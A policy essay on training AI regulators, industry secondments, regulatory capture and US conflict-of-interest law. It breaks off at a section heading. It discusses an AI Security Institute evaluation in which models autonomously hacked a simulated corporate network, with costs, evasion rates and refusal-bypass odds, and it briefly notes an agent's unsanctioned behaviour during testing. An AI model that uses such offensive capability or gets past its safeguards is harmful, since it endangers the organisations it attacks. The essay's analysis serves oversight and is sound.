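The United States has no general AI law, so state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, are among its most important AI regulators. In November 2025, Attorneys General Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, set up an AI task force with OpenAI and Microsoft. The task force would identify new problems, develop basic safeguards for developers to follow and act as a standing forum, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task Force* (2025). The Attorney General Alliance helps to run it. Crowell & Moring's *Bipartisan State Attorneys General and Industry Leaders Launch National Task Force* (2025) describes the alliance as a bipartisan nonprofit where attorneys general discuss policy and enforcement.

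The launch announcement did not specify teaching hours, a syllabus or how many officials would be trained. Duffy reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft team up with state law enforcers* that more states and developers were expected to join. Officials will presumably learn from the companies as they work together. This is awkward because the companies explaining AI's risks to officials are also helping to write the safeguards by which those officials may later judge them.

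Both founders had campaigned successfully against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, so they don't seem lenient toward the industry. Other officials who attend may be more so, and those with no other source of technical advice will find it hardest to disagree.

### An exercise: the Zero Energy test

A good exercise for any of these programmes would be to give officials a real evaluation and ask what they would do about it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, would be suitable. It reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network AISI had built.

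Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it over five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, which contained a weak route for models to find, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in and followed many standard defensive practices. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the typical times and costs.

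| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Officials should first notice that this table differs from much of the coverage, which featured GPT-6.2 Astra's best run. That run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, while a typical run took almost three times as long and cost more than three times as much. Some reports also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had needed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent those months building the test, so the comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would take to pass it.

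#### What follows from the result

The models can plan and carry out a complete attack on a reasonably well-protected network without human help. Besides trying known tricks, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its networks before. So a company can't assume it is safe just because it has fixed every flaw it knows about.

The result also supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level of danger. One criterion for that rating is that a model can invent and execute a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Progress has been fast. No model completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026, and that simulation had a planted route.

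Twelve successes out of twelve are strong evidence about this network, but a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed in all twelve runs about one time in twenty. More importantly, all twelve attempts were on the same network, so they can't show how often the model would succeed against different companies.

#### What doesn't follow

The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test can't show whether a model would escape detection, keep its access or do serious damage in a real company. At the median of 15.4 hours, a security team would have had well over a working day to notice something. Other evidence suggests that the absence of defenders matters. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a private evaluation of the older Astra model, found that the model succeeded in 52 percent of evasion tasks, hardly more than GPT-5.6 Sol's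 51 percent, although it was much better at finding and exploiting flaws.

A mistake in AISI's test setup also gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after breaking in. The result is therefore better evidence about what happens after a break-in than about the break-in itself. This is still worrying, since attackers often get in by tricking an employee. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and inside separately.

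OpenAI's safeguards were off. OpenAI reports that with them on, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An official should ask what happens to the remaining 8.5 percent. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, an attacker who made eight attempts would have slightly better than even odds of getting through at least once. In practice, attempts aren't independent, OpenAI watches for risky accounts and restricts them further, and a full attack needs the model's help many times. But the calculation shows why a high refusal rate alone doesn't establish that the safeguards will stop a persistent attacker.

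Safeguards also can't protect against models that anyone can download and change. In the AI Security Institute's internal evaluations in 2025, the best of these were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier. The gap later narrowed, although the institute warns that this doesn't predict whether they will match the most recent jumps in hacking ability. A regulator that dismissed the Zero Energy result because the public can't use the unprotected model might have less than a year before something similar was freely available.

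The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but fewer ways in. They had no internet access. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't defeat "fully hardened targets", which seems to contradict AISI only because the two testers meant different things by "hardened". Learning to check how testers define such terms is a valuable part of the exercise for officials.

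#### What a regulator could do next

A bank supervisor could reasonably ask banks how quickly they would detect an intruder already inside their systems, and have them test it. A data protection authority could review how long it gives companies to repair known flaws. Both steps would be in line with the NCSC's advice. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* says the NCSC advises IT teams to expose less to the internet and install security fixes within hours. The AI Office could ask OpenAI who can use the more permissive version of the model and how OpenAI monitors them.

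The result wouldn't justify telling every company that anyone with $50 can now break into its network. It also wouldn't justify ranking OpenAI's models as more dangerous than a competitor's, because AISI hasn't yet tested other developers' models on Zero Energy.

### Does the training work?

Governments tend to report what they spend on training and how many people receive it. In its January 2026 progress report, the British government counted more than a million AI courses delivered to workers and gave the size of its funds for regulators, but gave no measure of what the regulators had learned. Courses for officials often end with a satisfaction survey, on which a confident company speaker with good stories could score well without improving anyone's judgment.

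*The AI Regulatory Capability Framework and Self-Assessment Tool*, a free resource for regulators, is more thorough. The Turing announced plans for a tool of this kind in 2024. Regulators can use the tool to rate their overall capability, then look more closely at a particular stage of their work or a single activity. This should help managers decide what training to buy. But regulators are rating themselves, and staff who have never read a frontier safety report may overestimate how much of it they would understand.

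Britain has been more careful with training for businesses. It put £7.4 million, about twice the size of the AI Capability Fund, into helping small firms train their staff in AI. The UK government's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* describes a study that first recorded a baseline so that researchers could look for later changes. Regulators could also record a baseline for their own training.

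A better test of a course would measure decisions:

1. Recruit officials from several regulators and choose at random which half takes the course first. The others wait three months.
2. Before and after the course, give both groups an unfamiliar evaluation report with known weaknesses, such as a best run presented as typical. Ask each official to write a short recommendation.
3. Have experts mark the recommendations without knowing who took the course. They should take off marks for alarm that the evidence doesn't support as well as for dangers missed.
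4. Repeat the exercise six months later with a report on a newer model.

Marking both kinds of error is important because a frightening course could help officials spot more real dangers just by making them more likely to see danger in anything, including where there is none. The trial would need about 64 officials in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate improvement of half a standard deviation. The AI Office's team of 36 is too small to run it alone, but the DRCF's four regulators could probably run it together.

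Officials' work after a course would be another check on whether it had helped. If it had, they should ask developers more specific questions, such as how many attempts a model had at each task, and get answers that the company hadn't already published.

### When companies do the teaching

The usual objection to having a company's engineers teach regulators is that they will pass on their employer's view of risk along with their knowledge. Von Knebel describes a form of capture in which companies share only selected evidence with a regulator that can't check it.

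Trainers can sway officials without lying. An OpenAI engineer who taught the Zero Energy case could reassure them by stressing, truthfully, that the network had no defenders, that the safeguards were off and that the public version refuses most harmful requests. An engineer from a company that sells AI security products could use the same report, just as truthfully, to alarm them. Developers may also prefer to talk about criminal misuse of their models, for which they can offer safeguards, rather than accidents in their own testing or claims in their advertisements.

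One remedy is to have several people teach the same case. A developer's engineer could explain how the model works, an AISI tester could show how it failed, and an investigator of real attacks could describe what happens to victims. Officials would then see where the teachers disagree. Universities can help, but they aren't automatically neutral. Von Knebel notes that academics may also have industry funding. The Turing Institute runs the fellowship that Meta pays for.

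Regulators could also publish the course materials and say who wrote and paid for them. In Peru, the communications and energy regulators publish the comments they receive on proposed rules and explain why they accepted or rejected each one. A training body could do the same with changes that companies suggest to a syllabus. Outside experts could then spot missing subjects, though some details of attacks would have to stay private.

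The most useful remedy is probably to let officials test models themselves. They could run an open-weight model on a small isolated network, give it the same task with different instructions and tools, and watch its score change. They would then be less likely to accept a single score from anyone. The course would need computers and skilled instructors, so it would cost more than a lecture.

Some regulators already get practical experience through sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. Britain's medicines regulator has one for medical AI, and the Financial Conduct Authority runs another with the chip maker Nvidia. Von Knebel warns that a sandbox can cost a six-figure sum or more, may favour the companies that take part and can have little lasting benefit after it closes. Officials also learn mainly about the products that companies bring, which may not have the most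 dangerous abilities of a frontier model.

Testing those abilities also carries risks. The AI Security Institute has published a report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's routine cyber evaluations, and in October 2026 it described changes to make its testing more secure. A regulator's training laboratory would need similar precautions, with no connection to the internet or the regulator's systems.

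## Whether experts from industry tilt regulation towards industry

A company engineer who teaches a course for regulators goes home afterwards, but one on loan to a testing institute may spend two years choosing tests and advising officials. The argument against borrowing such people has three premises:

1. Regulators depend on industry for knowledge of frontier models.
2. Experts from industry bring its interests or outlook with them.
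3. Regulators' decisions shift in industry's favour as a result.

Regulators depend on industry, at least for knowledge of models that companies haven't yet released. *Law Proofing the Future* cites the scholar Thomas Metcalf, who argues that AI is also prone to regulatory capture because resources are concentrated in a few firms. It is harder to show that experts borrowed from industry favour it and that they change regulators' decisions. Researchers have studied this mainly in patents, accounting and banking.

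Even if all three premises are true, industry may not have captured the regulator. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. If an industry engineer persuades a regulator to drop a useless test, this is not capture, because the public loses nothing.

### Three routes to capture

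In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory of regulatory capture, established companies use regulation to keep competitors out. Later scholars also counted weak rules and lax enforcement as capture. Some critics have seen capture as nearly total. *The Benefits of Capture* (Reiss, 2012) describes a report by associates of the campaigner Ralph Nader that portrayed the US Food and Drug Administration as industry's puppet.

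In 2013, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss treated regulatory capture as a matter of degree. As von Knebel explains, they call capture "strong" when the public would be better off with no regulation, and "weak" when regulation still helps but much less than it could. James Kwak, writing about finance the same year, described cultural capture, which can happen without anyone offering officials anything. Officials come to see an industry's people as part of their own group, defer to their status or feel loyal to them as friends.

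Von Knebel distinguishes three routes to capture. An engineer on loan from OpenAI to CAISSI, for example, could favour OpenAI for any of these reasons:

- **Material:** she owns OpenAI shares or hopes for a promotion when she returns.
- **Cultural:** she trusts her old colleagues and shares their idea of a good test.
- **Informational:** OpenAI has told her about the tests that went well and not the ones that went badly.

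OpenAI could influence CAISSI through information without lending it an expert, because it can also choose what to tell CAISSI's permanent staff. The remedies differ too, since making a seconded expert sell her shares would remove one financial motive but wouldn't change whom she trusts.

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat a warning from Carpenter in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* that a rule matching what a company wanted isn't proof of capture. The company may have wanted a good rule. The most convincing studies therefore compare similar decisions by officials with and without ties to a firm, then look for separate evidence of which decisions were right.

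### Officials who may want a job in industry

Patent examiners provide some of the clearest evidence that the prospect of a job affects decisions. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) links just over a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them. Some examiners later join the law firms that file applications, usually for much higher pay. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within narrow technical fields, so examiners can't pick the strongest ones from a favourite firm.

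Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. Grant rates were also 6.2 to 11 percent higher for other firms with the same postcode as an examiner's future employer. This makes sense if examiners didn't know who would hire them and wanted to keep several firms happy. The favouritism was stronger in years when firms were hiring.

Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents than other patents did. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but the gap suggests that examiners were letting through weaker applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann don't claim that examiners made deals with firms, since an unspoken understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern.

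Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, behaved differently. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms. If those who left had gone easy on companies to please future employers, their cases should have ended in lighter penalties.

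SEC lawyers who later joined law firms did not, on average, tilt enforcement towards industry, and those who joined firms specialising in SEC work had got tougher results while at the SEC. Lawyers hired by firms at the 75th percentile of specialisation had won 28 percent more in damages than those hired by firms at the median. Their cases were also 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to name the chief executive as a defendant.

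One explanation is that a firm defending companies against the SEC needs someone who can handle difficult cases, so an SEC lawyer can impress it by being tough, whereas a firm that files patents benefits directly when an examiner grants one. However, DeHaan and colleagues found some weaker results among lawyers based in Washington and those who joined firms with many former SEC staff, perhaps because contacts mattered more there. They also couldn't see the cases that the SEC had decided not to bring, where leniency would be easiest to hide.

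Research on bank supervisors also gives little support to the idea that companies reward leniency with jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi compared movements of staff in and out of banking regulation across American states. More people moved in both directions when enforcement was intense. This fits a trade of favours less well than it fits "regulatory schooling", in which banks hire supervisors because they understand the rules. But the study measured flows of workers, so it can't rule out that individual supervisors did favours for particular banks.

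Investors value former regulators. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* examined executives whom American financial firms hired between 2001 and 2015. When a firm announced that it had hired a former regulator, its shares rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry. The price rise alone doesn't show whether investors expected expertise or special treatment.

Agency heads may behave differently from their staff. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their final year in office. DeHaan and colleagues also looked at trial lawyers' last year at the SEC, but they report weaker enforcement elsewhere in their study. Commissioners vote on policy as well as individual cases, so they have more to offer a future employer than staff do.

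Some regulators seem to accept lower pay to keep the option of an industry job. Limits on American federal employees' later private work apply only above a certain salary. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) used payroll data on 22 million of these employees and found that an unusual number earned just below that salary. The pattern was concentrated in agencies with broad regulatory powers. According to a summary by the business school Drexel LeBow, the paper estimates that removing all the limits would make regulators almost 3 percent more lenient, a modest effect for such a large change.

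### Officials with a current or former employer in industry

A seconded engineer already has an employer, so studies of regulators with existing industry ties are more relevant to AI than studies of regulators looking for industry jobs. Germany allowed senior officials on the panel that enforced accounting standards to serve on company boards at the same time. *Does Industry Employment of Active Regulators Weaken Oversight?* found that companies were less likely to face enforcement action after appointing one of these officials.

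After the appointments, auditors were more likely to express reservations about the companies' accounts, and the figures showed more signs of manipulation, so better accounts don't explain the drop in enforcement. If companies that expected trouble were keener to appoint a regulator, enforcement should have increased.

An official's former employer can matter even when the official has left it for good. The SEC hires many accountants from Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, the "Big Four" firms that audit most American public companies. In one study of SEC reviewers, 76 percent of the accountants had a connection to one of these firms, according to the McCombs School of Business' *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*. An SEC accountant who used to work at Deloitte may therefore have to check the accounts of a company that Deloitte audits.

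In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) examined more than 19,000 SEC reviews and the careers of over 250 accountants. Some of the company accounts under review contained errors that later had to be corrected, so the researchers knew what the reviewers should have found. Teams with a member who had worked for the company's auditor were about 30 percent less likely to catch the error.

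These teams asked fewer questions about the parts of the accounts that turned out to be wrong. When they asked the right question, they were less likely to get the company to correct its figures. The effect could last several years, although it weakened over time. It was also weaker for accountants who had worked elsewhere between leaving the audit firm and joining the SEC.

The accountants had no financial stake in the result, as one of the researchers explains in McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* They may have trusted their former colleagues too much, and they may also have learned the auditor's methods so well that nothing looked odd. A former OpenAI engineer could miss problems for the same reasons. If she had helped decide to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes, she might see no reason to question that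 choice in a later safety report.

DeHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and those who hadn't. Their sample was smaller (195 pairings of a lawyer with a case), and they compared the lawyers' records in general, not their treatment of former employers' clients. An official can be strict with most companies and still trust an old employer too much, so the result is compatible with Kubic and colleagues' findings.

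Senior officials usually get more attention than reviewers. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) found the evidence on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive and turned to the risks at the top of the agency. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) notes that conclusions about the revolving door vary between agencies. The SEC results suggest that they can also vary by job within one agency.

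Officials who go back to industry also take knowledge with them. George Mason University's *Do former regulators improve the quality of audits?* (2024) mentions former inspectors who tipped off KPMG about a regulator's inspection plans, but it cites research suggesting that former regulators may improve the audits at the firms they join. An engineer returning from CAISI could likewise help her company fix dangerous weaknesses or train its next model to do well on the government's tests.

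### How AI secondees differ

None of these studies followed AI specialists on loan. The table compares the officials in the four most relevant studies with an engineer whom a developer lends to a testing institute.

| Study | Officials' connection to industry | How the AI engineer differs |
|---|---|---|
| Tabakovic and Wollmann | Possible future job at a patent law firm | Knows which company she will work for |
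| deHaan and colleagues | Possible future job at a law firm | Has less need to impress a new employer |
| *Does Industry Employment of Active Regulators Weaken Oversight?* | Seat on a company board while in office | Is an employee, not a director, and has less power as an official |
| Kubic and colleagues | Past job at an audit firm | Expects to go back |

A patent examiner might need to please every company that could hire her, but a seconded engineer with a guaranteed job to return to does not. She also has less reason to build a reputation for toughness than an SEC lawyer might, because her employer already knows how good she is. Her employer still decides her promotions and future pay, though, and her managers may find out what she said about their model. The encouraging results for SEC lawyers are therefore a poor guide to secondments.

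Another problem is that secondments often last two years or less. The SEC accountants' bias faded as they spent longer away from their old firms, so a seconded engineer might leave just as she was becoming more independent, and her replacement would arrive with fresh ties to industry.

It is also hard to keep engineers away from companies they know because there are so few. A Google DeepMind engineer could test OpenAI's models instead of Google's, but she might be too harsh on a competitor or accept a weak method because both companies use it. If she helped set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, her advice would affect every developer, including Google.

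On the other hand, a testing institute can't approve or ban a model, so its staff have less to give a company than a patent examiner or an SEC commissioner. Their influence comes mostly from choosing what to test and how to describe the results. That is still a concern, because the SEC accountants went wrong partly by not asking the right questions.

Secondees from universities and nonprofits don't work for a company whose product is under review, but some may hope to work for a developer later, which puts them in a position more like the patent examiners'. Company engineers don't always share their employer's views. Someone who volunteers for two years of government testing may worry about AI more than most of her colleagues do, which could make regulation stricter.

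### Evidence from AI policy

Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts about industry influence in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews, mostly with people in the United States, and approached nobody who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The experts most often mentioned these routes:

| Route | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Steering which problems and solutions people discuss | 15 |
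| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Deference to the status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of those interviewed didn't think that industry had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the kind of capture Stigler described. Nobody suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak had described in finance. But the interviews took place before the EU began enforcing its rules for frontier models, and officials had had little time to form close ties with developers.

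The experts disagreed about whether the revolving door was a serious problem yet. Some expected it to become one when governments passed binding rules, because companies would then want to hire the people who had written them. Companies had helped pay for technical posts in government. A former congressional staffer said that more technical experts made offices somewhat less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. This could mean that company-funded experts weaken laws, or that people who understand the technology spot rules that wouldn't work.

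Because so much lobbying happens in private, these interviews are useful for finding out how influence might work, but they can't show how much any route changed a law. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting and nine of withheld information show only that the people Wei and colleagues interviewed were more familiar with agenda-setting, not that it is more powerful. The sample included no company staff, so it may also have missed cases in which companies tried to influence policy and failed.

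In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, published in June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues analysed 100 news articles and found 249 instances of what they consider mechanisms of capture. Ten were revolving-door cases: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, a public official still owned part of a company while in office.

These numbers depend heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. Revolving-door cases appeared in 24 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection, but in only about 5 percent of the 75 Reuters articles they found through a systematic search. The two people who read each article identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 before discussing their differences. The study also counts tactics such as lobbying as mechanisms of capture without checking whether policy changed as a result. Birhane and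 colleagues say that it doesn't measure how much capture occurs. It is better evidence of the variety of tactics companies use than of how well those tactics work.

Tran and colleagues tested whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material, which is one form of the informational route. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed American AI rules and government requests for information, and counted the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited less than any other kind of organisation. For comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

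Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, relied much more on laws and government documents than individual businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms leave the legal arguments to their associations. Businesses were no more likely than other organisations to cite their own research, but when they did, nearly two-thirds of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 percent for universities.

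The researchers found little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. This fits the earlier interviews, in which only one expert mentioned officials being overwhelmed with information, while nine mentioned companies controlling what they disclosed. However, counting citations can't detect test results that a company withheld. It also doesn't cover private meetings, where a company can explain its position without leaving sources for others to check.

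Together, these studies show that AI companies try hard to influence policy and have many ways to do it. None compares the decisions of officials who came from AI companies with those of their colleagues. Such a comparison would be needed before blaming secondments for a weak rule, but it would be difficult for now because there is little data. Kubic and colleagues had more than 19,000 reviews to work with, whereas CAISI had reported only about 40 evaluations by May 2026, most of them unpublished.

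### A regulator without experts

A regulator that keeps its distance from industry can also fall under industry's influence if nobody on its staff can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. It then has to accept the developer's account or reject it without a good reason. Von Knebel argues that understaffed agencies become dependent more easily because they can't check what companies tell them. Such an agency could still approve whatever a company's engineers recommended, even if it banned secondments and enforced strict ethics rules.

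According to von Knebel, Boeing lobbied for decades for the right to certify parts of its own work. Serious safety problems in the 737 MAX then went unnoticed because the company was, in effect, regulating itself. More engineers inside the American aviation regulator, including some from industry, might have asked better questions, but they would also have needed the authority to act on the answers.

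Byard (2020), in *Who Benefits from a Revolving Door Between the SEC and Public Accounting Firms?*, argues for hiring from industry. Byard, an accounting professor who spent a year as a visiting fellow at the SEC, points out that six firms audit more than 90 percent of major listed American companies. The SEC can hardly avoid hiring from them if it wants people who understand current practice. Retired partners would have fewer conflicts, but they may have left before new methods of data analysis became common. Recent experience matters even more in AI, where a method of monitoring models can become less reliable within months.

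He adds that the experts in the SEC's accounting office advise but don't decide, and that the commissioners also hear from economists and academics with no ties to audit firms. This is reassuring about policy advice, but less so about the routine reviews that Kubic and colleagues studied, because if a reviewer doesn't raise a problem there, perhaps nobody else will notice it. Byard's comparison with Europe is also weak. He partly credits the SEC's technical skill for the rise in foreign companies' share prices when they list in the United States, but American markets differ from European ones in many other ways.

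His main point still holds, because the realistic alternative to a biased expert may be someone who doesn't understand the report. Suppose 100 safety reports each contain one serious error, and an independent expert would find 50 of the errors. If ties to the developer reduced detection by 30 percent, as they did at the SEC, an expert seconded from that company would find 35. An impartial official with no technical background who found 20 would protect the public less well.

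The break-even point in this example is 35 errors. Nobody has measured how many errors an untrained official would find in a frontier safety report, and the SEC study compared accountants with each other, not with people who knew no accounting. The errors a secondee missed might also be the ones her company most wanted to hide, so a simple count could overstate her usefulness. A regulator could catch some of the errors she missed by having an academic or an AISI tester read the same reports, since they would be less likely to overlook the same ones.

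## Conflict-of-interest rules for seconded experts, and what they cost

Governments use conflict-of-interest rules to keep seconded experts out of decisions in which they have a stake, in addition to having someone else check their work. These rules work best against financial motives, because an agency can check who owns which shares. They do much less about an engineer's trust in her old colleagues. Each rule also discourages some of the people a testing institute needs.

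| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it misses | Whom it may deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of interests | Hidden shareholdings and outside jobs | Loyalty and friendship | People with complicated finances |
| Selling shares | Profiting from one's own decisions | A job to go back to | Engineers paid largely in stock |
| Recusal (staying out of a decision) | Judging one's own employer | Influence over general methods | Specialists who would have little left to do |
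| Limits on confidential information | Passing on documents and test results | What the expert remembers | People who want to return to similar work |
| Cooling-off period (a temporary bar on certain jobs or contacts) | Quick use of contacts; favours for a future employer | Favours for a job further off | Young engineers who expect to work for a developer |
| Public register of secondees | Secret placements | What the expert did once inside | People working on sensitive subjects |

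### American criminal law

Section 208 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 208) forbids an expert working for the US government from taking a substantial part in any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect her finances. Her spouse's financial interests count as hers, as do those of an outside employer or an organisation with which she is negotiating for a job. A METR researcher on loan to CAISI therefore couldn't help decide whether CAISI should pay METR to run tests, even if she owned no shares.

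Section 207 applies after a seconded expert leaves the government. If she worked substantially on a specific case, such as a contract or a research programme, she may never represent anyone else before the government on it. The section doesn't stop her from joining a company she dealt with or advising it in private.

Some employers' lawyers are more cautious than the law requires. MIT has told its staff that substantial work on a matter for the government rules out working on the same matter when they return, which the Institute for Law & AI cites as an example of the law's chilling effect. Such a rule could restrict an academic more than a developer's engineer, because the engineer should have avoided her employer's business throughout the secondment, whereas a university may want its researcher to join a programme she helped the government design.

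Section 209 forbids outside pay for government work. Both the company and the employee risk a fine or prison if they break it.

An agency can relax some of these rules by designating a temporary employee a "special government employee". Before she starts, the agency must estimate in good faith that she will work no more than 130 of the next 365 days. If the work unexpectedly takes longer, she keeps the status for the rest of that period. Her company can keep paying her usual salary, even for days when the government also pays her, and she has more freedom to accept fees for teaching, speaking and writing.

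Section 208 and the permanent ban in section 207 still apply to her, so the designation solves the pay problem but not the conflict of interest. It also covers only about half a working year, which would be enough for an engineer working two days a week but not for one working full time.

Most of these personal rules don't apply to contractors. An engineer who tested models for a contractor could own shares in the developer unless the contract prohibited it, so agencies need to write their own conflict clauses. Contractors can't make the government's decisions, but these clauses still matter because a contractor who designs a test chooses its questions.

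### Can secondees keep their company stock?

Technology companies pay many engineers partly in restricted stock units, which are promises to give an employee shares on set dates, when they "vest", if she still works there. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* covers such pay. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the office sees a potential conflict as soon as the company makes the promise, even if the shares will not vest for years.

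An employee who resigns normally loses her unvested stock. When OPM launched the Tech Force, Kupor said the agency was finalising ethics guidance so that experts on loan wouldn't lose stock options or other benefits, TechSpot reported. Section 209 was the main obstacle, because stock that vested during government service might count as illegal outside pay. *Pounding the Rock at OPM* (Kupor, 2026) called this an "existential challenge", since nearly everyone the programme wanted from the private sector would have such stock.

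The guidance came on 3 March 2026. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) concluded that stock can generally keep vesting while an employee is on unpaid leave in government. She earned it through earlier work, and her government service doesn't change the amount or the dates. The opinion binds the whole executive branch, and its reasoning could apply to other exchange programmes. It has several limits:

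- A company should nominate an employee only after it has made any discretionary stock awards to her.
- New stock awarded during her government service could count as illegal pay.
- Leave for government service shouldn't bring better benefits, such as longer health insurance, than leave for comparable reasons.
- The opinion doesn't cover the more complicated pay of top executives or stock from start-ups.

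The last limit matters for AI because the opinion's example is a large, publicly traded company, and a younger, privately held developer might need separate advice.

The Justice Department also didn't have to decide how recruits would avoid conflicts under section 208. OPM had asked it to assume that they would stay out of every matter affecting their own company and work on separate technical projects, not policy. That is realistic for an engineer who updates a housing database, but much less so at CAISI, which has agreements to test the models of just five developers.

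In Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026), Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, was most concerned about conflicts under section 208. He said that someone with AI stock advising the government on AI would have been "a no-go" in his time. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington asked whether recruits might steer decisions in their employers' favour. OPM replied that the opinion gave much-needed clarity and would help the government recruit top talent.

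The ruling removed a real obstacle, but there were others. The Tech Force wanted about 100 managers from companies, and nearly three months later only three or four were joining.

### An engineer with unvested stock

Suppose a Google DeepMind engineer joins CAISSI full time for a year on secondment. Her $900,000 of unvested stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company, vests evenly over three years, so she will receive $300,000 of it during that year. That is about one and a half times the top CAISSI salary.

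Selling her shares won't allow her to test Google's models. She can sell only vested shares, so she would have to give up the rest or ask Google to vest them early. Early vesting could itself break section 209, although the Justice Department once approved a similar deal because the company involved had made such agreements with other former staff for unrelated reasons. And while she is on leave, Google still employs her, so the law treats its financial interests as hers.

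She would have to resign with no arrangement to return, and would no longer be a secondee. Even then, federal ethics regulations generally keep new officials off specific cases involving an employer they left within the past year, unless the agency authorises them to take part. If she joined CAISI straight after resigning, the restriction would last her whole year there.

If a seconded expert keeps her Google stock and recuses herself, she can't test Google's Gemini models. Google has also invested in Anthropic, so she may not be able to test Claude either. A damaging report on a model from OpenAI, a competitor, could help Google. CAISI's ethics lawyers would have to decide whether that effect was direct and predictable enough for section 208 to apply.

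A waiver could let her legally do more of the work, though she would still have the same financial motive. Once she has disclosed her stock, the official responsible for her appointment can decide in writing that her interest isn't substantial enough to be likely to affect her work. That decision would be hard to defend for a test of Gemini when she expects $300,000 in Alphabet stock that year, but easier for general research on testing methods.

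| Task at CAISSI | Resigns and sells | Keeps stock and recuses herself | Gets a waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build software for running tests | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Test a Chinese open-weight model | Yes | Probably | Probably not needed |
| Test an OpenAI model | Yes | Depends on the likely effect on Google | Yes, if the waiver covers it |
| Help set a danger threshold for all frontier models | Yes | Probably not | Possibly, with close supervision |
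| Test Gemini | Usually not in the first year | No | Very hard to justify |

If she worked no more than 130 days, CAISI could make her a special government employee and Google could keep paying her salary, but she would have to recuse herself from the same matters.

An expert seconded from Google who must recuse herself can't use much of what she knows best. CAISSI can still get that knowledge through its testing agreement with Google, under which an engineer answers questions openly as the company's representative. Secondment makes more sense for skills that apply to many models, such as building tests or analysing an agent's logs.

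She will also learn things about Google's competitors. American law makes it a crime for an official to disclose a company's trade secrets without permission, which should stop her from taking a rival's test results back to Google. But she will still remember that a rival tried a particular safeguard and found that it didn't work. CAISI could reduce the problem by limiting which results she sees, but that would make her less useful to colleagues.

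### What Britain discloses

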